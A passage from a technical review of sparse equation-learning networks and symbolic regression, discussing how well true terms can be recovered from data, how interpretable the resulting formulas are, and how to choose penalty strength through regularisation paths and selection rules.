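Jacobson and colleagues tested nn-EQL on 31 physics equations from the AI-Feynman benchmark. All the selected formulas had a test R² above 0.99, but only 19 had the correct structure (a tree-edit distance of 0 from the true equation). Jacobson and colleagues say that search programs such as PySR often recover the exact structure more reliably on such problems, even with noisy data. The case for using the network therefore depends on other tasks, such as learning formulas from images.

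Removing more connections can move a formula closer to the truth or further from it. For the equation x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, the distance from the true formula rose and fell as pruning continued. The sparsest formula is therefore not necessarily the best one, and which formula ranks first depends on how heavily the user penalizes each connection.

The twelve wrong formulas also differ in how wrong they are. One of the true equations describes the directions in which the products of a particle decay fly apart:

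f = β(1 + α cos θ) = β + αβ cos θ

The learned formula contained the true terms plus some very small linear ones. Its distance from the true equation was not 0, but for most purposes the network had found that equation.

### Removing one term at a time

To separate important terms from leftovers, Jacobson and colleagues delete each term in turn:

1. Set aside some calibration data and compute the formula's absolute error at each point.
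2. Find the value that about 90% of these errors do not exceed. This is the 90% error bound.
3. Delete one term, leave all other coefficients unchanged, and compute the bound again.

For the decay equation, the bound was 0.018. Deleting one of the two true terms raised it to 12.0, and deleting the other raised it to 4.7. Deleting the false linear terms lowered it, so the formula was better without them.

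The result was less clear for the energy of a magnetic moment in a field, E = μ(1 + χ)B. The true terms are μχB and μB, each with coefficient 1, but the network learned coefficients of 1.328 and 0.793 and added several false terms. Deleting μχB raised the bound by 70, while deleting μB raised it by 12, about as much as deleting either of two false terms. The false terms partly compensate for the wrong coefficients, so the learned formula depends on them even though they are not in the physical law.

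When the full formula fits well, deleting a term without a refit leaves an error about as large as the term itself. The test therefore mostly measures the size of a term. Jacobson and colleagues warn that a term can score low if another one nearly duplicates it. Suppose the truth is sin x, the data lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and training has returned

ŷ = 0.88x + 0.10 sin x

This formula is within 0.01 of the truth everywhere in the range, and its 90% error bound on noise-free data is 0.005. Deleting the sine raises the bound to 0.04, and deleting x raises it to 0.39. The false term, x, seems ten times as important as the true term, the sine, because most of the coefficient has shifted to it.

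Refitting after each deletion would correct the ranking, but with realistic noise it would still not show which term is the true one. Deleting x would return the sine's coefficient to 1 and eliminate the error, while deleting the sine would raise the coefficient of x to 0.975 and leave a typical error of only 0.003. With noise in the data, either term would seem unnecessary as long as the other one stayed.

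### How much noise hides a sine

Recovery depends strongly on the range of the data, as the same two terms show. Between −0.5 and 0.5, x and sin x differ by at most 0.021, and their correlation is 0.99994. Training can bring them closer by adjusting the coefficient of x. The best multiple, 0.975x, has a typical distance from sin x of d = 0.0031.

Suppose a user fits each term separately to n noisy measurements of sin x and keeps the one with the lower squared error. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing x is about

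Φ(−d√n / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 100 measurements and σ = 0.1, this probability is 44%, hardly better than tossing a coin. It drops to 6% for σ = 0.01 and is practically zero for σ = 0.001. To choose correctly 95% of the time, the user needs about (3.3σ/d)² measurements. For σ = 0.1 this gives:

| Range of x | Largest difference between x and sin x | Typical difference after fitting | Measurements needed |
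|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.0031 | 11,000 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.024 | 190 |
| −2 to 2 | 1.09 | 0.16 | 4 |

Doubling the range from ±0.5 to ±1 reduces the number of measurements needed by a factor of almost 60, while halving the noise reduces it only by a factor of four. Choosing between two formulas with one term each is also unusually easy. Training a network involves selecting among many combinations of terms at once, and an L1 penalty adds its own bias.

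### When the system itself limits the data

Experimenters cannot always control the range. A system that changes over time visits only certain states, and candidate terms may hardly differ in those states. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, studied this with Lorenz-84, a simple model of the atmosphere with three variables. Depending on the forcing, one number in its equations, the system settles at a fixed point, repeats a loop or moves chaotically, while the terms stay the same.

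They tried to recover the equations with SINDy, the sparse regression method of Brunton and colleagues, and with PySR. Their score is 1 if all terms and coefficients are correct, and it gives partial credit for inaccurate coefficients. A coefficient of 0.9 instead of 1, for example, earns 0.85. The results, for data without noise, were:

| Motion | SINDy, list with extra terms | PySR, extra terms allowed | SINDy, true terms only | PySR, true terms only |
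|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Small loop | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Large loop or chaos | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |

About 2,100 data points were enough for the large loop and for chaotic motion. Even 10,000 did not help for the fixed point, because every data point repeats the same state. Knowing the true terms in advance made up for the small loop's limited variety but not for the fixed point's complete lack of it. Chaotic motion had no consistent advantage over the large loop.

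Gallo and colleagues also removed every true term from the list of candidate terms, so SINDy's formulas could not contain any. The recovery score was then at most 0.16, but for two of the five small-loop data sets the formulas still reached an R² of 1.00 on held-out data.

A calculation before training can reveal the risk of this problem. It uses the moment matrix, a table of the average product of each pair of candidate terms over the data points. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue measures how much the predictions change when the coefficients change in the direction that affects the predictions least. In the Lorenz-84 data, this eigenvalue was 0 for the fixed point, 0.00006 for the small loop, and between 0.0016 and 0.005 for the other motions.

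With only two terms, each scaled to an average square of 1, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation. For x and sin x, it is 0.00006 on the range ±0.5 and 0.022 on ±2. More data from the same motion can help when the eigenvalue is small. When it is exactly zero, no amount of such data can separate some equations, because they agree at every state the system visits. For example, a planet on a circular orbit stays at the same distance from its star, so a spring of the right stiffness would produce the same motion as gravity.

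Gallo and colleagues have not tested the eigenvalue as a predictor of recovery on its own.

### What applies to networks

The recovery scores from the Lorenz-84 study are for sparse regression and a search program. Gallo and colleagues did not test neural networks and say it remains open whether their findings hold for them. Zhao and Yu's condition for when the lasso finds the true terms may not carry over to networks either, because it assumes a fixed list of columns. But if two equations agree at every data point, a network can't distinguish them by their errors either, because exact indistinguishability is a property of the data.

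Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, proved a result for networks themselves, including equation learners. They consider laws that give the rate of change of a quantity u in time from u and its derivatives in space. They assume that the network can express a valid law, that the measurements become complete and free of noise, and that training always finds the lowest possible loss. In the limit, the network recovers a law with the smallest penalty among those it can express that agree with the data. This law is guaranteed to be the true one only if no other law agrees with the data.

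One of their examples shows what happens otherwise. For u = exp(x − t), the derivative in space, uₓ, equals u everywhere. The rate of change in time, uₜ, is −u, so every equation

uₜ = a₁u + a₂uₓ with a₁ + a₂ = −1

is correct. Their network returned −0.982u − 0.016uₓ. As with any pair of identical terms, an L1 penalty gives no reason to prefer this split to, say, −0.5u − 0.5uₓ.

In another example the data allow only one law, uₜ = u + 2uₓ. The network returned

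uₜ = 1.006u + 2.116uₓ − 0.005uₓ² − 0.535

Both true terms survive, but so do two false ones, which partly offset the excess in the coefficient of uₓ. The theorem does not rule out false terms in real training runs, where some noise remains and the optimiser may stop at a local minimum. Morina and colleagues report that some of their runs on a harder system whose equation contains a fraction ended in local minima.

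### Copper boundaries without a known formula

In most scientific applications nobody can check the structure. The 96 simulated copper boundaries of Jacobson and colleagues are such a case. The task is to predict the energy of a boundary from the angle θ between the two crystals, which ranges from 0° to 180°. Theory provides a formula for small angles, but no single formula covers the full range. One PySR run gave

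(0.68√θ − 0.67) log[cos(4.59θ + 0.8) + 1.31] + 0.54

with θ in radians. nn-EQL returned a long sum that begins

−7.65θ² sin⁴θ + 8.96θ sin⁵θ + 2.18θ³ sin³θ + …

The two formulas have almost nothing in common. The accuracy of nn-EQL's formula falls within the range of the PySR results, so accuracy does not identify a single structure.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest that their term-by-term analysis can narrow the choice. The three terms shown account for much of the response, and the researchers propose testing these relationships in further simulations. But at 90° the three terms are −18.9, 14.1 and 8.4, while the PySR formula puts the whole energy at 0.57, so the terms largely cancel. Deleting any of them would ruin the prediction, but that does not show they are the true terms, because large terms that cancel can also arise when a network approximates a function it does not have.

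The simulated energies also drop to sharp minima near 50.5° and 109.5°. The PySR formula and the leading terms from nn-EQL are smooth at these angles, so they round off the minima. Both are therefore probably approximations, whatever their R².

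## Whether people can understand the surviving terms

Researchers offer the surviving terms as an explanation, so someone has to be able to understand them. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) reviews work on finding equations from data and notes that researchers in this area constantly use the word "interpretable", hesitate to define it, and often treat it as a synonym for "sparse". But a sparse formula can still be hard to understand, depending on what the reader wants to do with it.

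### What understanding can mean

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes simulatability from decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Geisler and colleagues adopt both ideas for their material laws.

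A model can be decomposable without being simple enough for a person to follow, and the reverse is also possible. In a weighted sum of 500 blood measurements, people may understand each term, but nobody could follow the whole calculation. A person can calculate ŷ = 3z + 2 in seconds, but can't interpret the result without knowing what z is.

Scientists usually also want each coefficient in a formula to have a physical meaning and a unit, which is a strict form of decomposability. They usually want the reader to be able to predict how the output changes when an input changes, without recalculating everything.

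Coefficients can seem clearer than they are, because their values can depend on which other terms are in the model. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. In the running example, the coefficient of sin x is 0.8 in the two-term formula and 0.50 in the five-term formula, which fits almost equally well near zero.

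### A stiffness and a nested sum

The simplest law in the eight-term material network has one term, ψ = c₁(I₁ − 3). The deformation measure I₁ has no unit, so c₁ has units of energy per volume, the same as pressure. If c₁ is 1 kilopascal (kPa), a shear of γ produces a stress of 2γ kPa.

This law meets most of the criteria. The calculation is one multiplication, and doubling the shear doubles the stress. The coefficient is half the shear stiffness, which an engineer can measure. I₁ is the hardest part to picture.

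An exponential term, c₂[exp(a₂(I₁ − 3)) − 1], takes more care to interpret because its two parameters have to be considered together. Its stiffness in small shear is 2a₂c₂, so c₂ alone is not a stiffness. A material with c₂ = 10 kPa and a₂ = 0.1 starts out exactly as stiff as one with c₂ = 1 kPa and a₂ = 1. The rate a₂ also determines how quickly the material stiffens after that.

The formula that Jacobson and colleagues found for copper boundaries meets none of the criteria. Its fourth term is

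6.26θ sin³θ sin(0.95θ + 1.20 sin θ)

The formula's large terms mostly cancel, so a reader cannot estimate the energy from the leading ones. No theory explains why the energy should contain θ² sin⁴θ. The coefficients have units of energy per area, but they do not correspond to properties that can be measured separately. A reader must differentiate the entire sum to find out whether the energy rises or falls at a given angle. Still, the formula is in closed form and uses only operations taught in school.

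### A survey on reading formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, measured how well people read formulas. They generated 1,000 formulas at random and put them into an online quiz with eight questions per person, each with four possible answers. Half of the questions tested simulatability. One example asked for the value of

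(5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14)

at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, which is about −41. The other half tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves while one variable changes, for example whether it always has a value. Respondents also rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

The quiz drew 334 people and 2,672 answers. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with similar features and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then fitted a weighted sum to the 73 groups that had enough answers, using an elastic net:

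score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Symbols are all variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and roots, and a nesting is one such operation applied directly to another. If powers also count as non-arithmetic, the examples get these scores:

| Formula | Symbols | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Nestings | Score |
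|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2γ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 78.0 |
| 1.5x² + 0.8 sin x | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 67.8 |
| the five-term formula | 25 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 54.0 |
| first four copper terms | 49 | 27 | 12 | 4 | −3.0 |

Real answers cannot receive a negative score. The formulas in the quiz had at most 31 symbols, so the copper formula is far outside the range the survey covered.

The score is only a rough guide even within that range, with an R² of about 0.5 on groups left out of the fit. The respondents came from the researchers' own institutes, a Reddit forum for casual mathematics, and Twitter, so they probably knew more mathematics than most people. The questions didn't cover physical meaning.

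The score still reveals a weakness in penalties that count terms. Adding a term such as 3x lowers the score by 1.8 points, while wrapping a function in a sine lowers it by 8.6. An L0 penalty in an equation learner counts connections, whatever functions they join. When Virgolin and colleagues guided a formula search with their score instead of length, the search often returned longer formulas with fewer non-arithmetic operations. These formulas also predicted better on most of their data sets. Virgolin and colleagues judged by inspection that the most complex of these formulas were at least as readable as those from a search for short formulas.

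### Measures of complexity

Most programs measure a formula's complexity by counting its symbols, but *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) noted that length reflects simplicity and interpretability only to some extent. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that researchers still use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably while calculating them in different ways.

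A different approach is to measure how hard it is to do something specific with a formula. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Beyond Size-Based Metrics*, chose the task of working out how the output responds when one input changes. The difficulty often comes from a variable that appears more than once. In the formula for the frequency of light from a moving source,

ω = ω₀ (1 + v/c)/√(1 − v²/c²)

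the speed v is in both the numerator and the denominator. When v is negative and becomes more so, both of them shrink, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

An earlier paper, *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2024), therefore proposed formulas in which each variable appears only once. It rewrites the example as ω = ω₀ s(v/c) and plots the function s, which rises throughout. If two parts of a formula share no variables, their ranges also combine simply. When one factor lies between 1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 5, the product lies between 3 and 10. This fails for x(1 − x) with x between 0 and 1, where each factor ranges from 0 to 1 but the product never exceeds 0.25. Of the 100 physics formulas in a standard benchmark, 86 can be written with each variable appearing once.

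### Whether a readable model helps its users

People who can read a model do not necessarily make better decisions with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum, the simplest kind of formula.

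The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some got a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one with eight. Half of the people with each model saw its coefficients, and the other half saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed. A fifth group had no model.

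Participants who saw the two coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the hidden eight-input model, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions.

The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who didn't see them. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices ten times lower, gave the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worse at guessing the model's predictions than every other group, including people who saw no coefficients.

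Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload made participants who saw the coefficients worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between participants who saw coefficients and those who didn't almost disappeared. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments.

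The participants were members of the public working online, with less time and knowledge than a scientist studying a material law. *SRBench++* (2025) comes closer to scientific use by adding experts' judgements of interpretability to a comparison of 12 symbolic regression programs. The apartment study is still relevant to sparse formulas because seeing a coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom, which is easy to read and has a unit, made people less likely to notice where the formula fails.

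### Formulas in variables that a network has learned

Some formulas are short because another network does most of the computation. Jacobson and colleagues applied nn-EQL to Mechanical MNIST, a set of simulated materials based on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with each digit 100 times as stiff as its background. The task is to predict a material's strain energy after it is stretched by 50%.

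PySR, working directly on the 784 pixels, returned

ŷ = √x₃₂₉ + √(x₃₂₆ + x₅₇₆ + x₅₇₉) + 141.93

Each input has a clear meaning, the material at one point, but the test R² was only 0.434. nn-EQL instead trains together with an encoder, a network that condenses the image into a few numbers. After pruning, four terms remained:

ŷ = 1.213z₁² + 2.274z₁z₂ + 11.363z₂ + 158.080

This formula reached an R² of 0.944 on 1,000 new images. Anyone can calculate it from z₁ and z₂, but it is not decomposable in Lipton's sense until someone explains these two variables.

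To trace z₁ and z₂ back to the image, Jacobson and colleagues multiply each pixel's value by the rate at which the variable changes with that pixel. The results form a map of the regions that raise or lower the variable. The maps for z₁ and z₂ highlight different regions, but they describe small changes to one image and do not define z₁ in general, for example as the thickness of the digit's strokes. Lipton also warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map of this type.

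The encoder also seems to compute most of the answer. Since z₂ has a correlation of 0.969 with the strain energy, a straight line in z₂ alone would give an R² of about 0.94, almost the same as the whole formula. The formula does not show how the encoder computes z₂ from the image, which is the difficult part to explain.

The surviving terms are not even unique. Define u = z₁ and v = z₂ + 0.533z₁. The formula then becomes

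ŷ = 2.274uv + 11.363v − 6.061u + 158.080

Every prediction is the same, but a linear term has replaced the square. The encoder's last layer is a plain weighted sum, so it could equally have produced u and v instead of z₁ and z₂. The support of such a formula can therefore be interpreted only together with its encoder.

### Tracing hardness back to a diffraction pattern

The other example from Jacobson and colleagues uses real measurements of 784 thin films of platinum and gold. The input is an X-ray diffraction pattern, a curve whose peaks reflect the size, spacing and orientation of the crystals in the film. An encoder condenses the pattern to z₀ and z₁, and nn-EQL gives the hardness as

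3.9 + 0.24z₁ + 0.143z₀ − 0.0203z₀² + 0.0078z₀z₁ + 0.0067z₁² − 0.0011z₀³ − 0.0019z₀²z₁ + 0.00013z₀⁴

The R² is 0.87 on the training data and 0.73 on the test data. None of the features that specialists normally read from the pattern gives an R² above 0.50 on its own.

Here the researchers could compare the learned variables with known features: the widths and positions of the two main peaks and the ratio of their heights. They held z₀ nearly constant, increased z₁, and found the measured film closest to each point. They repeated this at ten levels of z₀, then swapped the roles of the two variables.

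As z₁ rises, both peaks become broader, which indicates smaller crystals. Metals with smaller crystals are usually harder, so the positive coefficient of z₁ makes sense. But the peaks also move to higher angles and the ratio of their heights falls. The coefficient 0.24 therefore combines at least three changes and does not measure the effect of any one of them.

As z₀ rises, the peaks become narrower, which indicates larger crystals, yet z₀ also has a positive linear coefficient. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that larger crystals can accompany greater hardness when the crystals have a particular orientation, an explanation that a reader could not have guessed from the formula.

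The shift in the peaks is also ambiguous. Jacobson and colleagues interpret it as compression of the film, but a higher share of platinum would move the peaks in the same direction, because atoms are closer together in platinum than in gold. Correlations with known features suggest what a learned variable may represent, but they can't separate causes that change together or show what else the variable contains.

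### The objection to closed form

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar argue that researchers place too much value on closed form. Any sigmoid network, like the tanh network, is technically in closed form but isn't readable. People can also understand relationships that have no short formula.

In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, they ran PySR on the measured stress in aluminium at 300 °C as it stretches until it breaks. An engineer can read such a curve easily: the stress first rises in a straight line, then the metal yields, and eventually the stress falls until the metal breaks. The PySR formula with five symbols had an R² of only 0.529. With 18 symbols the R² was 0.970, but the formula was

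168 cos((7.23 − cos(exp(−421x)))(x − 2.03)) − 88.1

None of its parts corresponds to a stage in the behaviour of the metal.

Their alternative combines arithmetic with learned curves that the reader looks at as plots. They tested it on the temperature t of a mass m of water that starts as ice at temperature t₀ and receives energy E. PySR reached an R² of 0.867 with 40 symbols. Their method found

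t = s₁(E/m + s₂(t₀))

with an R² of 0.999. The plot of s₂ is nearly a straight line, and s₁ rises in steps, with flat sections where the ice melts and the water boils. The width of the first flat section gives the heat needed to melt a gram of ice as 78.85 calories (the true value is 79.72), and the slope for liquid water gives its heat capacity as 1.01 instead of 1.00. So the learned curves have physical meaning and units without having a formula.

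In *No Equations Needed*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) regard an equation as merely a medium for describing behaviour. A doctor looking at the concentration of a drug in the blood, for example, wants to know how high it peaks, when it peaks and whether the drug disappears. They fitted SINDy equations of different lengths to such data. A two-term equation had an average error of 0.112 within the measured period. Allowing up to 15 terms reduced that error to 0.020, but the error beyond the measured period was 77.6. They write that such long equations "may be no more interpretable than a black box model".

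Their own model predicts the shape of the curve directly. After they required the concentration to approach zero, the model's error was 0.018 within the period and 0.015 beyond it. A plot shows how the peak grows with the starting concentration. The published version handles only one changing quantity and can't represent endless oscillations. Kacprzyk's thesis, *Transparent machine learning for scientific modelling beyond closed-form equations* (2026), extends it to several quantities.

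### What a short formula still offers

These examples count against long formulas more than against short ones. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar themselves say that concise equations suit mathematical analysis, and *D-CIPHER* (2022) likewise defends closed-form equations because scientists can inspect them closely. A formula allows checks that a plot does not. The two-term drug equation is

dx/dt = 5.56 − 43.10xt

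where x is the concentration and t is time. For large t, the right-hand side can stay near zero only if x is close to 0.129/t. The concentration therefore tends to zero, as it should, and this holds for every starting value and far beyond the data. The equation fits poorly, but a reader can prove how it behaves.

Differentiating a formula can also correct a hasty interpretation of its terms. Jacobson and colleagues write that the term 0.00013z₀⁴ governs the hardness when z₀ is above 10.3, because it is then larger than the linear term. But at z₀ = 10.3 the negative quadratic term is larger in magnitude than both. With z₁ = 0, the formula's slope there is about −0.06, so a small increase in z₀ lowers the predicted hardness even though the two terms they compare are positive.

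Readers can also check explanations in words against the exact formula. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) notes that even fairly small formulas can be hard to understand for specialists without a strong background in mathematics, and that a language model's description may sound convincing without matching the formula. It proposes translating the description back into a formula and comparing the result with the original.

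Perhaps the strongest argument for formulas is that they can be compared with theory, but this works best for terms the theory already contains. The coefficient c₁ has a clear meaning because engineers knew the law long before any network selected it. A new term lacks this background at first, and *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* questions whether a discovery can be both novel and interpretable.

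### The limit of scale

Most demonstrations of these methods use small networks and few inputs. The original equation learner's artificial tests used four inputs, and the eight-term material network used two measures of deformation. The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. A complete cubic polynomial has 10 terms for two inputs, 286 for ten inputs and about 81 million for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Even if training removed 99.9% of them, about 81,000 would remain. An encoder avoids this growth, but then someone has to explain the learned variables.

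Sparsity can help people study much larger networks. In November 2025, OpenAI published research on language models trained with most of their weights at zero. Researchers can find circuits in these models, which are small groups of connected units that together perform a task. The circuits show how information passes through the model, but they do not give a short equation for its output.

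## How the terms change with the penalty and the data sample

A formula from a penalised network depends on the chosen penalty strength and the particular measurements used. One can test how much a surviving term depends on either by varying them and recording which terms remain.

### Building a regularisation path

A regularisation path follows the coefficients and support of a model as the penalty strength λ changes. For a network, the steps are:

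1. Choose a grid of values for λ that grow by a constant factor, plus λ = 0. The largest should remove every term.
2. Train the network at each λ with the same data, seed and number of steps.
3. Apply the same cutoff each time, and record the support and the coefficients.
4. Refit each support without the penalty, and compute the error on held-out data before and after the refit.

Because the penalty also shrinks the surviving terms, only the error after the refit shows what the missing terms cost.

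In the lasso, a small change in λ changes the coefficients only slightly. But a network can end in a different local minimum at each λ, so its set of nonzero weights may change abruptly. Starting each run from the result of the previous one makes the path smoother, but weights trapped at zero may then never become nonzero again. In *Discovering uncertainty*, McCulloch and Kuhl (2025) trained each penalised run for 2,000 epochs without the penalty and then 2,000 with it.

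### Why a term can leave and return

Even the lasso does not always drop terms one after another as λ rises. Take three candidate terms, each scaled so that its squared values average 1. The terms x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Suppose that least squares without a penalty gives 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.2x₃. The lasso path is then:

| λ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Extra error | Extra error after refit |
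|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.27 | 3.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1.37 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.68 | 1.18 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.94 | 1.44 | −0.12 | 0.002 | 0 |

(The extra error is the increase in mean squared error over the fit without a penalty.)

As the penalty weakens, the term x₃ disappears at λ = 0.28 and returns below λ = 0.025 with the opposite sign. It resembles the sum of x₁ and x₂, so under a strong penalty a single coefficient on x₃ can represent part of the effect of both. Under a weaker penalty, the coefficients on x₁ and x₂ represent that effect directly. The separate contribution of x₃ is small and negative, so it appears only when the penalty is weak. A refit at λ = 0.8 would change the coefficient on x₃ from 0.37 to −0.2. Such a change of sign is a warning that a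 term is representing the effects of other terms.

The support with only x₁ and x₂ lasts over an elevenfold range of λ. This is evidence that the selection is stable, because it does not depend on the exact penalty, but not evidence that it is correct. The path is the same whether the coefficient of −0.2 is real, in which case the stable support lacks a true term, or comes from noise. Noise could produce such a coefficient fairly easily. With 100 measurements and noise of standard deviation 1, an x₃ with no real effect would get a coefficient at least this far from zero in about 29% of data sets.

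Without noise, the long interval would be misleading. If the law contained only x₁ and x₂, the lasso would keep x₃ however weak the penalty, because the total for x₃ in Zhao and Yu's condition is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1. The interval without x₃ appears only if the true coefficient of x₃ is negative, so the stable support would wrongly omit x₃.

For a system of several equations, the path should list the terms of each equation separately. A total that falls from six to three may mean that three equations have each lost a false term, or that one equation has lost its entire right-hand side, so its quantity never changes in the model. Losing the entire right-hand side is most likely for a quantity that changes slowly, since removing its terms adds little to the total error unless the user rescales the equations.

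### A sweep on a known material law

Geisler and colleagues varied the penalty on the first of their test materials, whose energy is 0.5(I₁ − 3)² + 0.2(I₂ − 3). They trained on 150 points from three ways of stretching the material and tested on 1,000 points from a wider region. They switched pruning off and gave the L1 penalty and the penalty on coupled components the same strength:

| Penalty strength | Components left | Training error | Test error |
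|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, each depending on I₁ and I₂ | 0.13% | 0.26% |
| 0.001 | 3, one in I₁ and two in I₂ | 0.44% | 0.63% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54% | 1.4% |

The errors are averages over three runs per setting. Geisler and colleagues show the components of only one network per setting, so readers cannot tell from the sweep whether the three runs produced the same structure.

The network with the lowest test error had five coupled components and resembled the law least, so choosing the penalty by test error would have selected it. No penalty on the grid gave exactly two components, but the grid had only two nonzero values, a factor of 100 apart. Pruning at 0.001 gave the correct two components.

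The network had already separated the law correctly in the result with three components. Two of those components depended only on I₂, so they added up to a single curve in I₂, and pruning only had to remove the duplicate. Pruning allows only one component per combination of measures, which suits this law but would cause an error for a material that needs two different products of I₁ and I₂.

A penalty strength that works well for one problem may work poorly for another. In a different test, Geisler and colleagues learned a law from the simulated deformation of a plate with three holes and the force needed to stretch it. With an L1 strength of 0.1 and pruning, they recovered the correct two components. The data error in that test measures force imbalances instead of energy errors, so the same λ has a different weight relative to it.

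Like the penalty, the data affected which law the network produced. With the settings that had given the correct two components, noise below 5% of the largest energy made little difference. From 5% upwards, some of the five runs at each noise level ended with one component. One such network, trained with 10% noise, combined I₁ and I₂ in a single product and had a test error of 1.4%. Its curve for I₂ had a kink near I₂ = 6 that the true law lacks. The structure was reliable with more than about 30 data points for each way of stretching, but training with fewer could produce a different law.

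### Rules for choosing λ

Choosing the λ with the lowest held-out error usually leaves too many terms. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, showed this with data on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which removed any real link between those genes and vitamin production. They chose λ by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and averages the errors. The lasso model still contained 14 of the shuffled genes. A penalty strong enough to exclude them would also have shrunk the useful coefficients and raised the held-out error.

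A common remedy is to accept a slightly higher error in return for fewer terms. McCulloch and Kuhl used this rule for a surgical mesh, a knitted fabric that they stretched in two directions at once. Their constitutive network has 14 terms and predicts both the average stress and how much it varies between samples of the mesh. In one version the coefficients vary independently from sample to sample, and in the other they can vary together. The penalty is L0.5. The error is the negative log likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the measurements a higher probability:

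| Penalty strength | Terms, independent | Held-out error | Terms, correlated | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4.427 | 10 | 4.306 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 4.426 | 8 | 4.305 |
| 0.03 | 6 | 4.428 | 8 | 4.313 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 4.452 | 4 | 4.340 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 4.503 | 4 | 4.343 |
| 1.00 | 3 | 4.577 | 3 | 4.630 |

Among the models whose held-out error is within 0.1 of the lowest, McCulloch and Kuhl choose the one with the fewest terms. This gives five terms for the independent version and four for the correlated one, both at a penalty strength of 0.10. The 0.1 tolerance is a matter of judgement. For the independent version, a tolerance of 0.02 would give six terms and 0.16 would give three.

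In the independent version, the number of terms rises from five to six as the penalty triples from 0.10 to 0.30. The L0.5 penalty is not convex and the starting weights were random, so the table cannot show whether the larger penalty or the starting weights caused the increase.

The two selected formulas share only one term, an exponential of the squared stretch along the stiffest fibres, but they agree much more closely in which deformation measures they use. Both contain a term for I₂ and terms for the stretch in the same fibre directions. Where one has a square, the other often has an exponential that behaves like a square at small deformations. Only the term in I₁ has no counterpart in the correlated version.

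The one-standard-error rule sets its tolerance from the data. The user averages each formula's error over several validation sets, estimates the uncertainty of the lowest average (its standard error), and selects the smallest formula whose average is within one standard error of the lowest. If the lowest average is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.03, the user would select a shorter formula with an average error of 0.52 instead. The standard error shrinks as the number of validation sets grows, so using more sets usually leads to longer formulas. If the sets share the same errors, the estimated standard error is too small.

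Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Then Select*, compared the one-standard-error rule with choosing the formula that had the lowest average validation error. They tried to recover two known equations from data with 10% noise, in 20 runs altogether. The one-standard-error rule selected exactly the right terms in 19 runs, and choosing the lowest error did so in 10. Both methods used the same candidate formulas, refitted coefficients and validation sets.

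Other rules add a fixed amount for each weight or term to a measure of the error. Jacobson and colleagues, for example, add 0.25 to 1 per connection when they rank nn-EQL's formulas. In their score, adding 1 corresponds to the Akaike information criterion, a standard score in statistics. The Bayesian information criterion adds ½ log N, which is 2.3 for N = 100 measurements and 3.5 for 1,000.

In the three-term example, with 100 measurements and noise of standard deviation 1, including x₃ lowers the error part of the score by about 0.56. A penalty of 0.25 per term therefore keeps x₃, while a penalty of 1 removes it. If 1,000 measurements gave the same coefficients, the reduction would be 5.6, and both information criteria would keep the term. With a fixed tolerance in the error, the larger sample would not have this effect.

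### Stability selection

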